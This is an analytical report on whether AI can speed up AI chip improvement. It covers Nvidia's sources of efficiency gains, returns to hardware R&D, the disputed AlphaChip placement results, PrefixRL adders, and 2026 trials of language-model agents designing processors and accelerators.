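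The format also matters for the recent part of Epoch's series. The GB200 and GB300 have the same 16-bit speed, but the GB300 scores a third higher per dollar. The difference probably comes from the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic, since the newer chip is unlikely to have been cheaper. GB300s made up 53 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2025. Rating them by 16-bit speed instead would lower growth between the first and last quarters from about 40 percent a year to roughly 30 percent.

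### Nvidia's breakdown of its own gains

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has estimated how much each kind of improvement contributed. His slides for the 2023 Hot Chips conference, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (NVIDIA, 2023), compare the K20X of 2012, at about 4 trillion operations per second, with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200, a Blackwell chip that reaches 20,000 trillion.

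| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Can designers repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× | A few more steps at most, each harder |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | Almost used up |
| Process technology | 2.5× | 3× | No, it depends on fabs |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | Perhaps, if models tolerate it |
| Die size | none | 2× | Yes, but more silicon costs more |
| Total | 1,000× | 4,800× | |

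These figures are gains per GPU, not per dollar. They also compare 32-bit arithmetic on the oldest chip with the shortest format on the newest, and count operations that the newer chips skip. Both choices make the total as large as possible. Dally has a reason to emphasise architecture, since that is Nvidia's own work while the process technology comes from its suppliers. The factors are round numbers, but his explanations of them are specific enough for readers to judge which gains could happen again.

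**Number formats.** To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other. Halving the length of both numbers so cuts the energy needed to about a quarter, as Dally explained in a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). Nvidia has gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and then 4. In his totals, Dally counts the first two halvings as a factor of four each and the last as a factor of two.

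The drop from 16 bits to 4 can happen only once, and only two halvings remain between 4 bits and a single bit. Dally thinks chips can go well below 4 bits and mentions coding methods that average less than one bit per value, but he expects the next steps to be harder than the move from 32 bits to 16.

Even the 4-bit format needed some ingenuity. Nvidia's version gives every group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, so it uses 4.5 bits per number. It also cuts off rare extreme values so that the 16 levels can cover the common ones more finely, which makes 4 bits nearly as accurate as 6. AI could plausibly help design such formats, because researchers can test them in simulation. But few bits are left to remove, which limits the total gain.

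**Complex instructions.** A GPU uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction, however much arithmetic the instruction does. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules, compared with 1.5 picojoules for one multiplication and addition, so the K20X used 20 times as much energy on overhead as on arithmetic. A tensor-core instruction does 128 operations at once, which cut the overhead to 22 percent of the arithmetic energy. On current GPUs it is about 11 percent. This reduction came almost entirely from better design, but eliminating the remaining overhead would save only about a tenth of the energy.

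**Sparsity.** Many of the weights in a neural network are close to zero and can be removed. Since the A100, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip two weights in every four, which doubles their effective speed. Developers first have to prune the model to fit that pattern and retrain it. Dally co-wrote a paper on pruning in 2015, then spent four or five years trying to design hardware that could exploit it, and several of his designs failed. AI that could test designs faster might have shortened that search. A chip that skipped three weights in four could double the speed again, but only for models that still work well after losing that many.

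Nvidia's B200 GPU consists of two dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, joined by advanced packaging. Dally says Nvidia "kind of cheated" by counting the pair as one GPU. Adding dies makes a GPU faster but does little to raise FLOP per dollar unless the silicon also gets cheaper.

**Process technology.** Dally attributes only a threefold gain in performance per watt to the move from 28 nm to 4 nm. The node names suggest a sevenfold improvement, but they are partly marketing, and the spacing between the metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three. Dally expects diminishing returns from future nodes.

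The table's two columns differ only by the step from the H100 to the B200. In that step, number formats and die size each contributed a factor of two, and process technology contributed a factor of 1.2. Complex instructions and sparsity added no further gain.

Epoch's data fit this account. The GB200 has 2.5 times the H100's 16-bit speed but 1.76 times its performance per dollar, so it costs about 1.4 times as much. It has two dies, while the H100 has one. Of the 1.76-fold gain, a factor of about 1.4 therefore came from a lower price per die and only about 1.25 from faster dies. Some of that price drop may reflect Nvidia's pricing and profit margins instead of lower production costs.

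Users have also gained from better software. In the same talk, Dally said that H100s ran 2.5 to 3 times faster on MLPerf, a set of standard AI benchmarks, after six months of software tuning. Engineers can repeat this work for each new chip, although the chip's peak speed limits the gains. AI that writes better low-level code could therefore make computing cheaper without designing any hardware.

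### The accelerator wall

Dally's figures make design look much more important than process technology. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) found almost the opposite. It examined how much of the improvement in specialised chips came from more and better transistors, and how much from using them well.

To find out, they built a model of a chip's physical potential from the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. The model uses a chip's process node, size or transistor count, clock speed and power limit to estimate how fast it should be. They divide the actual improvement by the improvement the model predicts, and call the result the chip specialisation return. A return of 2 means that the newer chip does twice as much with the same physical resources. The return includes gains from algorithms and software as well as from hardware design.

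| Application | Total gain in speed | Gain after removing transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-mining chips | 510× | 1.7× |
| Video-decoding chips | 64× | Below 1× for the fastest |
| Games on GPUs | 13 to 16× | 1.0 to 1.6× |
| Image recognition on reprogrammable chips | 9 to 24× | Up to 6× |

In the three older applications, nearly all the progress came from transistors. A GPU architecture from 2016 used its physical resources about as well as one built on a process four generations older. The first architectures on a new process often did worse than their predecessors, because designers needed time to learn how to use it. In Bitcoin mining, performance per unit of area rose about 600,000-fold from an ordinary processor to the best specialised chips. Most of the gain from specialisation came from changing the type of chip, and later generations added little.

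Image recognition was the exception, probably because it was still young. Researchers were finding new ways to map neural networks onto hardware, including mathematical shortcuts that reduced the number of multiplications. Fuchs and Wentzlaff, writing for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, argued that a calculation can fit onto a given set of transistors in only a limited number of ways, and that each improvement can be used only once. They expected AI chips to reach the same limit as the field matured. Dally's breakdown is consistent with this, since the large gain from complex instructions had nearly run out by the B200.

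Their numerical forecasts are harder to check. They projected that image-recognition chips would become 2.1 to 3.4 times faster by the 5 nm node, which they treated as the last, though fabs have since continued past it. Nvidia's H100, made on a 4 nm-class process, has about eight times the V100's 16-bit tensor-core speed. But their projection was for reprogrammable chips with a 150-watt power budget, so the comparison shows only that a different kind of AI chip improved more.

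Dally's disagreement with Fuchs and Wentzlaff is partly about how to divide the credit. Dally credits process technology only with the improvement in performance per watt, while Fuchs and Wentzlaff also credit it with the additional transistors. If wires are three times closer together in both directions, up to nine times as many circuits fit in the same area, and tensor cores need that space. Dally attributes their speed to the instruction that uses them, but under the accelerator-wall method, much of it would count as a gain from the transistors. Neither division is wrong, because the gain needed both the instruction and the transistors. For AI chip design, this means that even an excellent architect limited to an old process probably could not have achieved all of Dally's 12.5-fold gain.

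### Research effort and Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It held for decades, but only because companies kept adding researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimates that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing semiconductor companies' R&D spending by the wages of skilled workers. By this measure, each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by about 7 percent a year.

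This implies a return close to Davidson's. Over 43 years, transistor density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. That is about five doublings of density for each doubling of research effort. Research got harder, but effort grew exponentially, which was enough to keep density growing exponentially.

This calculation uses transistor density, so shorter number formats can't have inflated the result. But density comes mainly from research on manufacturing processes and equipment, which AI chip designers don't do. The calculation is therefore stronger evidence for a return of about five on the industry's process research than on design.

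### How far to trust five doublings per doubling

Davidson's estimate of the return on R&D in the Open Philanthropy report depends on which kind of FLOP he counted. If cumulative R&D grew by 5 percent a year, the rate Davidson gives for the recent past, it went through about two-thirds of a doubling between the P100 and the GB300. The table shows the return this implies for each way of comparing the two chips.

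| Numbers used | Doublings of FLOP per dollar | Implied return to R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit on both chips | 0.6 | 1 |
| 16-bit on both chips | 4.6 | 7 |
| Bit-operations | 5.2 | 8 |
| 32-bit on the P100, 4-bit on the GB300 | 8.2 | 12 |

R&D spending probably grew faster than 5 percent a year during the AI boom. If the cumulative total grew by 10 percent a year, all these returns would be half as large. A return of five is within the range at either growth rate, but the range includes both a feedback loop that quickly accelerates and one that barely sustains itself.

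The estimate also credits R&D with gains that may have other causes. In Epoch's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from under $4 billion in early 2023 to about $60 billion in late 2025. Larger orders spread fixed costs over more chips and give manufacturers more practice. Higher sales also fund more research, so research and sales grow together even where the sales are what lowers the cost. When two quantities grow smoothly for decades, the ratio of their growth rates can be calculated whether or not one causes the other.

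Chip companies also benefited from research they didn't pay for. Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* lists advances in materials, optics, precision manufacturing and factory automation among the sources of progress. Estimates that leave out that research overstate the return to chip R&D.

Flamm also describes an earlier form of the feedback loop, in which cheaper computers made it cheaper to model and engineer new chips, which led to still cheaper computers. The historical return therefore already includes decades of improvement in design software. Adding the full effect of AI design tools to the historical trend would count some of the gain twice, so a forecaster should add only what the tools contribute beyond the usual rate of automation.

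The most serious problem with applying Davidson's estimate to AI chip design is that it treats all hardware research as one input. Design and process research each made the other more valuable, as the disagreement between Dally and the accelerator-wall study illustrates. The estimate could be right for the industry as a whole even if doubling the design effort alone would have achieved very little. Estimating a separate return to design would require data on the design effort for each generation and the gain that design alone produced. Dally puts the effort behind a new GPU at 3,000 person-years, but one figure doesn't show how effort has changed over time.

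There is still a good case for using the estimate, because extending the price trend instead would assume that additional research has no effect. Some of the errors also work in opposite directions, since unpaid research from other fields makes the return look too high, while measuring FLOP per dollar in a fixed format makes it look too low.

Although many gains can happen only once, the average return can hold steady if researchers keep finding new sources of improvement at about the same rate. Chipmakers have never relied on repeating one improvement. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, reports Dally's view that each new processor needs newly invented ingredients. Dally's 2024 slides suggest another tenfold gain in efficiency, or 3.3 doublings, from number formats, sparsity and moving data less. Nvidia achieved more than ten doublings in performance per watt over the previous 12 years.

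A return of five is therefore a reasonable starting point for hardware R&D as a whole, as long as forecasters also try values as low as one or two. It is a poor guide to AI that only designs chips, because Nvidia's largest design gains came from replacing general-purpose arithmetic with low-precision numbers and matrix instructions, and today's chips already have both.

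## Controlled comparisons: machine learning for chip layout and circuits

Unlike the historical record, controlled comparisons can isolate the effect of better design. Researchers give the same circuit to a machine-learning system and to engineers or conventional software, keep the process node fixed, and measure the resulting layouts. The most disputed of these comparisons involve AlphaChip, a Google system for macro placement, which is an early step in laying out a chip.

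### How AlphaChip places macros

Engineers divide a large chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a computing core. A block in one of Google's TPUs contains up to a few hundred macros, which are large ready-made components such as memory arrays, and millions of standard cells, which are small logic gates. The netlist records how these components connect. Macro placement means choosing a position for each macro before software arranges the standard cells and routes the wires. A poor choice lengthens the wires, which increases power use and signal delay, or crowds too many wires into one area.

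In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Nature, 2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues treated macro placement as a kind of game. There are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways to place 1,000 components on a grid of 1,000 cells, and design software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

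At each step, the program receives a description of the netlist, the macros it has already placed and the macro that comes next. This is the state. Its action is to put that macro in one cell of a grid, typically about 30 cells on each side. It can't choose cells where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense. The largest macros go first. Once they are all in place, a simpler program positions the standard cells in clusters, treating the connections between them as springs. Only then does AlphaChip get its reward:

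reward = −wire length − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

The program estimates wire length by drawing the smallest rectangle around each set of connected components and adding up half of each rectangle's perimeter. Congestion is the average demand for wiring space in the busiest 10 percent of grid cells, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. These quantities are a proxy for what engineers want, a small, fast and efficient chip. Evaluating each example exactly would take hours, which is too slow because AlphaChip needs tens of thousands of examples to learn from.

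Conventional placement software starts from scratch on each new block, whereas AlphaChip can be trained on earlier ones. For the main experiment, Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks, then fine-tuned it on each new block for up to six hours on 16 GPUs. In a separate test on Ariane, an open-source processor, the pre-trained version reached a good placement more than 30 hours sooner than a version without pre-training.

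### Google's tests and its use in TPUs

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip with the TPU design team on five blocks it had not been trained on beforehand. The percentages below are calculated from their results. The last column shows how late the slowest signal arrived, in picoseconds.

| Block | Area | Power | Wire length | Worst delay, human to AlphaChip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1% | −4.0% | +0.3% | 136 to 84 |
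| 2 | −16.3% | −12.1% | −6.1% | 75 to 59 |
| 3 | −0.2% | −2.8% | +0.3% | 18 to 11 |
| 4 | −0.5% | +1.8% | −2.3% | 58 to 52 |
| 5 | −0.6% | +1.5% | −3.7% | 107 to 68 |

AlphaChip improved the worst delay on every block, but most of its savings in area and power came from block 2. Across all five blocks, it used 2.6 percent less area and 3.8 percent less power, but without block 2 the savings were only 0.3 and 0.9 percent. The total time by which signals missed their deadlines, another standard measure, was worse on three of the five blocks. The TPU team supplied the figures for its own layouts and may have used a slightly different version of the evaluation software, so differences of a fraction of a percent mean little.

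AlphaChip also did better than RePlAce, an academic placement program, which produced unusable layouts for three of the blocks. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, includes a test against simulated annealing. This decades-old method makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. To avoid settling too early on a mediocre layout, it also keeps some changes that make the layout worse, but fewer as the run goes on. After 18 hours, annealing's layouts had 14.4 percent more wire and 24.1 percent more congestion than AlphaChip's had after six.

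Google has also reported larger trials. *Circuit Training*, a Google presentation by Guadarrama, compared AlphaChip with human experts on 37 blocks of the TPU v5. AlphaChip's layouts were better on 26, equal on seven and worse on four. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) describes a study from May 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing who or what had made them. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 blocks to four and another by 15 to one, with ties on the rest. Human experts came second overall. Outsiders can't repeat either trial because Google has not published the blocks.

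According to Goldie and colleagues, Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. It also used seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip's advantage over the TPU team grew with each TPU generation, and that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

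This adoption is good evidence that the layouts work. Goldie and colleagues write that it took a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was ahead on the usual measures, because the team had to avoid unnecessary risks. But Google didn't build a version of Trillium without AlphaChip for comparison, so the adoption doesn't show how much faster or cheaper AlphaChip made the chip, or whether other software would have done as well.

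### The dispute over AlphaChip

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) carried out the main outside test. They have since repeated it with changes that respond to Google's criticisms, and a journal accepted the new version, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025. The three studies differ in several ways that affect the results.

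| | Google, 2021 | UCSD, 2023 | UCSD, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test designs | Five TPU blocks | Three open-source designs | The same three, plus enlarged versions of Google's Ariane |
| Process node | 7 nm or below | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |
| Compared with | Engineers, RePlAce | Engineers, RePlAce, annealing, commercial software, Nvidia's AutoDMP | Engineers, RePlAce, annealing, commercial software |
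| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released model, trained on 20 TPU blocks |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Processes collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |

The open-source designs were Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (220) and MemPool Group (324). In 2023, Cheng and colleagues concluded that both human engineers and simulated annealing produced better layouts than AlphaChip. Their annealing program could make more kinds of changes than Google's and started from more sensible layouts. They also ran 320 copies of it for 12.5 hours and kept the best result. In 2022, a group inside Google had reached a similar conclusion about annealing, but Google declined to publish the group's paper.

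In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) combined the evidence from UCSD and the unpublished Google paper without running new experiments. He concluded that AlphaChip was slower than its competitors and did worse than engineers, annealing and commercial software. He also argued that the Nature paper left out most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results and contained errors that undermined its integrity. A revised version of his paper, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, appeared in November 2024.

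Goldie and colleagues replied the same month. They pointed out that Markov was a co-author of the unpublished Google paper and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Goldie and Mirhoseini led the development of AlphaChip, so they also have an interest in the outcome. By their account, Nature investigated the complaints, decided that little needed correcting, and published an addendum in September 2024.

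Goldie and colleagues' main technical objections were to the UCSD experiment. Cheng and colleagues had not pre-trained AlphaChip, an omission Goldie and colleagues compared to testing a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. The UCSD team also used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, and stopped training before it had converged on at least four of the six test cases. Goldie and colleagues added that congestion arises differently on nodes below 10 nm, so results from 45 and 12 nm might not carry over.

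### What happened when UCSD ran the tests again

For the new version, Cheng and colleagues started from the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024. They trained for up to 400 rounds, twice the number suggested in Google's instructions, and added 7 nm designs. Their runs on Google's version of Ariane scored slightly better than Google's published reference result, so they were probably running AlphaChip correctly. They also improved their annealing program, which now periodically copies the best layouts and continues from them, and needs only a quarter as many processors as before.

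Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training matters. On the 7 nm BlackParrot design, starting from Google's pre-trained model shortened the finished wiring by 22 percent compared with training from scratch. But compared with the pre-trained model's result, the wiring was 18 percent shorter with annealing and 31 percent shorter with Cadence's commercial software.

Annealing produced shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine combinations of design and process, and a better proxy score in six. AlphaChip was more competitive on timing, with smaller total missed deadlines than annealing in five of the nine according to the published figures, though the paper's text counts six. Human engineers did better overall in five of the six larger cases.

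The largest 7 nm design, MemPool Group, shows how much the choice of measure matters.

| Method | Proxy score (lower is better) | Wire length | Power | Cell area | Total missed deadlines | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.06 | 27.2 m | 1,402 mW | 339,535 µm² | 629 ns | 113 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 1.14 | 26.9 m | 1,402 mW | 338,798 µm² | 941 ns | 10 hours |
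| RePlAce | 1.59 | 26.2 m | 1,387 mW | 338,781 µm² | 820 ns | 0.6 hours |
| Cadence software | 1.54 | 23.3 m | 1,343 mW | 338,559 µm² | 225 ns | 1.1 hours |
| Human engineers | 1.61 | 24.6 m | 1,354 mW | 338,457 µm² | 193 ns | Under 12 hours |

AlphaChip's layout has the best proxy score, which AlphaChip was trained to optimize, but also the longest wires. The layouts with the worst proxy scores include the two best on timing and power. The differences between layouts are smaller on measures closer to what a chip buyer pays for. Cadence's wires are 15 percent shorter than AlphaChip's, but its layout uses only 4 percent less power and 0.3 percent less cell area.

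Cheng and colleagues tested the proxy by ranking 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane by proxy score and by their final measurements. For two randomly chosen layouts, the one with the better proxy score also had shorter wires about 70 percent of the time. It had the better result for total missed deadlines about 55 percent of the time, hardly more than chance. These percentages follow from the rank correlations they reported, 0.40 and 0.09.

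Goldie and colleagues had already replied to a similar result in the 2023 study, arguing that machine-learning systems often train on a goal only loosely related to the real one, as when a language model learns by predicting the next word. They also objected that the study considered only layouts with good proxy scores. This objection is reasonable and applies to the new test too. Among layouts with similar scores, other influences on the final measurements matter relatively more, so the correlation is lower than it would be across good and bad layouts together. But a design team chooses among good layouts, so the proxy's weakness there still matters.

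AlphaChip also used far more computing power. Cheng and colleagues report that it used 21,507 processor-hours for BlackParrot at 45 nm, compared with 896 for annealing and less than three for Cadence's software. At the cloud prices they give, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36. Both amounts are tiny compared with the price of a tape-out, so a more expensive method would still be worth using if its layouts were better.

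### Facts and fairness

The new UCSD tests settle some of the factual disagreements. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaChip's wires were up to 10 percent shorter when it was first given a rough layout from another program. Goldie and colleagues denied that the rough layout mattered, and the new results support them.

Goldie and colleagues also complained that UCSD had compared AlphaChip with commercial software released years later. Cheng and colleagues responded by testing older versions of Cadence's program, including one from 2019. On the 7 nm Ariane design, the 2019 version's layout still used 13 percent less wire than AlphaChip's, although signals in AlphaChip's layout missed their timing deadlines by less in total.

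Both groups agree that Google released two components of AlphaChip only as compiled programs, without source code. Goldie and colleagues still consider the method fully open because anyone can run it, while Cheng and colleagues say that neither the code nor the data are fully available.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what counts as a fair test. Google pre-trained its model on TPU blocks, but UCSD tested it on general-purpose processors. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that Google's researchers recommend pre-training on blocks like the ones a user wants to design. Cheng and colleagues tried this with altered copies of their test designs, but their model did worse than Google's, and some pre-training runs failed to converge. They didn't have Google's large collection of varied blocks from earlier generations of the same product. Their main comparison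 also leaves out a newer option in Google's code that positions standard cells with a better program, because they wanted to test the method as published in 2021.

Everyone can check the results only on public designs. Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine, asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results showing AlphaChip's performance, but they supplied none. Goldie and colleagues say they have published results on Ariane and on a set of contest designs from 2015, and that no open designs exist for the most advanced nodes.

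Goldie and colleagues report that a second team at Google reproduced the Nature results before releasing the code. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by researchers outside Google. Several researchers outside UCSD have reproduced the annealing results from Cheng and colleagues.

These findings are compatible if AlphaChip works well on TPU blocks after training on similar ones, but has no general advantage over good conventional software. That seems the most likely explanation, though outsiders can't test the claim about TPU blocks. To estimate what machine learning adds, forecasters should compare it with the best existing software as well as with engineers. On public designs, AlphaChip adds little or nothing compared with that software.

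### Smaller adders from Nvidia

Reinforcement learning has a clearer success on a much smaller problem. An adder, the circuit that adds two numbers, has to work out which positions receive a carry from the positions to their right. A position creates a carry if both of its input bits are 1, written g = 1, and passes on an incoming carry if exactly one of them is 1, written p = 1. The circuit can merge two neighbouring groups of positions with the rule

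(g, p) ∘ (g′, p′) = (g or (p and g′), p and p′)

where the group on the right has the primes. The order of merging doesn't affect the answer, as long as the positions stay in sequence, but it does affect the size and speed of the circuit. A 32-bit adder that merges one position at a time is small but needs 31 steps in a row. One that merges groups in parallel can finish in five steps but takes up more area. Many arrangements lie between these extremes.

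In *PrefixRL*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022) trained a reinforcement-learning system at Nvidia to design small, fast adders. The system builds an adder on a grid, and synthesis software then measures its area and delay. Its 32-bit adders took up to 16.0 percent less area than existing designs with the same delay, and its 64-bit adders took up to 30.2 percent less. The system's adders matched or beat the earlier designs across the range of delays tested. Roy and colleagues also trained the system with open-source tools and then moved its adders to an industrial cell library, where they were smaller and faster than those a commercial tool produced.

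PrefixRL avoids AlphaChip's problem with proxies because an adder is small enough for synthesis software to measure during training, whereas a full TPU block would take hours to evaluate each time. But improving a small circuit has little effect on the whole chip. If adders took up 5 percent of a chip's area, for example, making all of them 30 percent smaller would shrink the chip by 1.5 percent. OpenAI's first chip, covered in a later section, also has arithmetic circuits that AI helped to optimise.

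### Placement research since AlphaChip

Researchers have since changed how they apply reinforcement learning to placement. AlphaChip gets no reward until it has placed every macro, so it has difficulty learning which moves helped. *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (2024) instead has the program adjust an existing complete layout. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) replaces the hand-written reward with one that a program infers from human experts' layouts. Engineers consider many things that AlphaChip's reward formula omits, such as power delivery and the space around each macro.

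Newer benchmarks suggest that the difficulty extends beyond AlphaChip. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, tested six AI placement methods on 20 circuits, including CPUs, GPUs and AI processors. It measured the finished designs rather than proxies and found the results unsatisfactory. The benchmark's developers blamed this partly on overlooked features of good layouts, such as regular arrangements of macros and a sensible path for data.

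Even so, proxies remain popular because they are quick to calculate. In 2026, the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the start-up Partcl held a placement contest on a set of older IBM circuits and ranked the entries by average proxy cost. The winning team scored 0.9507, according to naveenvenkat's *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*. Given the UCSD results, a lower score in such a contest is weak evidence of a better chip. Other researchers have moved on to language-model agents that write code and operate the design tools.

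### From a better block to cheaper computing

All these tests start with a fixed circuit on a fixed process node and measure the percentage change in area, power or timing. The result for one block can't simply be applied to the whole chip, because other blocks may gain less, and the slowest one can limit the speed of the rest.

Even a gain across the whole chip is a one-time gain, like the gain from releasing a chip early. Suppose every part of an accelerator shrank by 2.6 percent, the total for Google's five blocks, and the price of computing fell by the same proportion. That would equal a little over three weeks of improvement in FLOP per dollar at the recent growth rate of 49 percent a year.

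For growth to stay higher, the tools have to keep getting better. If AI layouts were 3 percent smaller than human ones in one generation, 4 percent in the next and 5 percent in the one after, then after the first generation only the extra percentage point each time would add to growth. Google DeepMind's report that AlphaChip's lead has widened with each TPU therefore matters more for growth than the size of the lead in any one TPU. But that lead is measured in wire length, and the UCSD results show that large differences in wire length can come with small differences in area and power.

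Automating placement alone also saves only a modest share of design time. Mirhoseini and colleagues estimated that AlphaChip could save thousands of hours of human effort for each TPU generation. Dally's figure of 3,000 person-years for a new Nvidia GPU is about six million working hours, so saving even 10,000 hours would reduce the work on a project that size by less than 0.2 percent.

Placement tests could still underestimate the value of automation because they begin after the architects have finished. Mirhoseini and colleagues argued that fast placement would let architects try many more designs, since they could estimate each layout without waiting months for engineers to produce it. AlphaChip can place a block in less than a second if it skips the adaptation step, though the layout is worse. If these quick layouts are good enough to help architects reject bad designs, they could be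 worth more than a slightly smaller block. Measuring this benefit would require a different experiment, in which teams with and without the tool each design a chip from the same specification.

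## Trials of AI agents that write and verify chip designs

AlphaChip and PrefixRL each handle one narrow step of chip design. Language-model agents can attempt nearly all of it, because much of the work is writing text and running programs. During 2026, agents produced complete layouts for small processors, and at least one design went to a factory. These trials are better evidence about how much time and labour design takes than about the quality of the chips.

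### How an agent works through a design

Verkor's Design Conductor is a harness, a program that gives language models tools, memory and instructions. Its first published design, from December 2025, was a small CPU called VerCore. Krishna and colleagues gave Design Conductor a 219-word specification, manuals for the open instruction set RISC-V, and Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor. The specification's targets were a clock speed of 1.6 GHz and an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction.

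The agent began with a written proposal, then reviewed it by tracing example instructions through the design one clock cycle at a time. For each RTL module, it wrote the code and a testbench, which the module had to pass before the agent went on. Next it ran whole programs on the simulated CPU and compared the results with Spike's. In one run, the CPU wrote a value to the wrong register. The agent used a Python script to search the simulator's record of every signal and traced the error to a jump instruction. The CPU had already fetched the instructions after the jump and should have discarded them, but it executed them.

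Once the programs ran correctly, the agent worked on speed. It ran free layout software, found which signals arrived too late, and changed the RTL to shorten their paths. To choose between two ways of handling branches in a program, it completed a layout for each. After 12 hours, VerCore had reached 1.48 GHz, somewhat short of the goal.

The agent depended heavily on the tools' reports. It once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster, as if RTL were ordinary software, and wasted effort on this before a timing report revealed the mistake. The agent also depended on the wording of the specification. Without the limit on cycles per instruction, it sometimes designed a much slower processor.

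### Benchmarks for writing and checking RTL

Letting an agent run the tools more times doesn't always improve its results. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey from November, describes a controlled study on CVDP, a benchmark of hardware design problems. In that study, agents that looped without much structure could do worse than a model that answered a careful prompt once. Newer systems therefore divide the work. ACE-RTL, for example, pairs a model trained on RTL with a general reasoning model, and separates the roles of writing code, criticising it and coordinating the process.

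Complete processors are a harder test than short problems. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, from October 2026, describes a core that agents built up in stages from a very simple one. The finished core can handle three instructions at once and start them out of order when their inputs are ready. It scored 5.61 per megahertz on CoreMark, a standard test for small processors, which is 12 percent above the published result for NaxRiscv, an existing RISC-V core. VerCore scored 3,261, or only 2.2 per megahertz, but it is a simpler kind of processor and runs at a much higher clock speed.

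Agents can also improve designs that people have already optimised. In *From Seed to BLOOM* (Fletcher and Karandikar, 2026), an agent system improved the Berkeley Out-of-Order Machine, a leading open-source processor core. Without human intervention, the system found bottlenecks in simulations, rewrote the RTL, and checked how the changes affected area and the slowest signal path. It greatly increased performance on SPEC CPU2017, a set of demanding programs that processor designers commonly use. Because the starting design is public and fairly sophisticated, the comparison is more informative than one with an unnamed or deliberately simple core.

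Researchers often measure verification by coverage, the share of a design's features that the tests have exercised. *VeriSegue* (2026), which combines reinforcement learning with a language model to generate tests, lists 99,234 coverage points in the open-source processor CVA6. Of these, 95,504 record only whether a signal has switched between 0 and 1, while 1,990 record which branches the tests have taken. Tests that missed half of the branches but hit everything else would still score 99 percent. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the circuit's output was right, so a design with a high score can still have bugs.

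### From specification to layout

The table compares five designs that AI agents developed from a specification or a general idea into either a layout or a working version on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

| Design | Size and process | Clock speed | Human input | Silicon made? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore CPU, March 2026 | 0.0028 mm² without caches, ASAP7 | 1.48 GHz | 219-word specification | No |
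| Encryption core, May 2026 | About 0.11 mm², ASAP7 | 3.2 GHz | Short brief and later advice | No |
| VerTQ accelerator, May 2026 | Estimated 5.7 mm², TSMC 16 nm | 125 MHz on FPGA | Brief of about a page | No |
| Redwood accelerator, August 2026 | Projected for Samsung 8 nm | 250 MHz on FPGA | Specification by two architects | No |
| Frostbite CPU, November 2026 | 0.792 mm² for four tiles, 7 nm | 500 MHz in layout | Choice of test programs, specification language | No |

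These designs are tiny compared with AI chips. Nearly 300,000 VerCores would fit on an 800 mm² accelerator die. VerCore and the encryption core use ASAP7, which TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* describes as an academic design kit that models a 7 nm-class process. A team would have to adapt either design to a real factory's rules before manufacturing it.

VerTQ is closer to the hardware that matters for FLOP per dollar. It reduces the memory a language model needs by compressing the data the model keeps about earlier words. According to *Design Conductor 2.0*, Verkor's updated system designed VerTQ in 80 hours, using models released in April 2026. The brief specified what the block should do, and the agent chose the architecture. Some people in the industry had suggested VerCore was easy because the models had seen open RISC-V designs in training. That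 objection applies less to VerTQ, since Verkor knew of no existing hardware for its compression algorithm.

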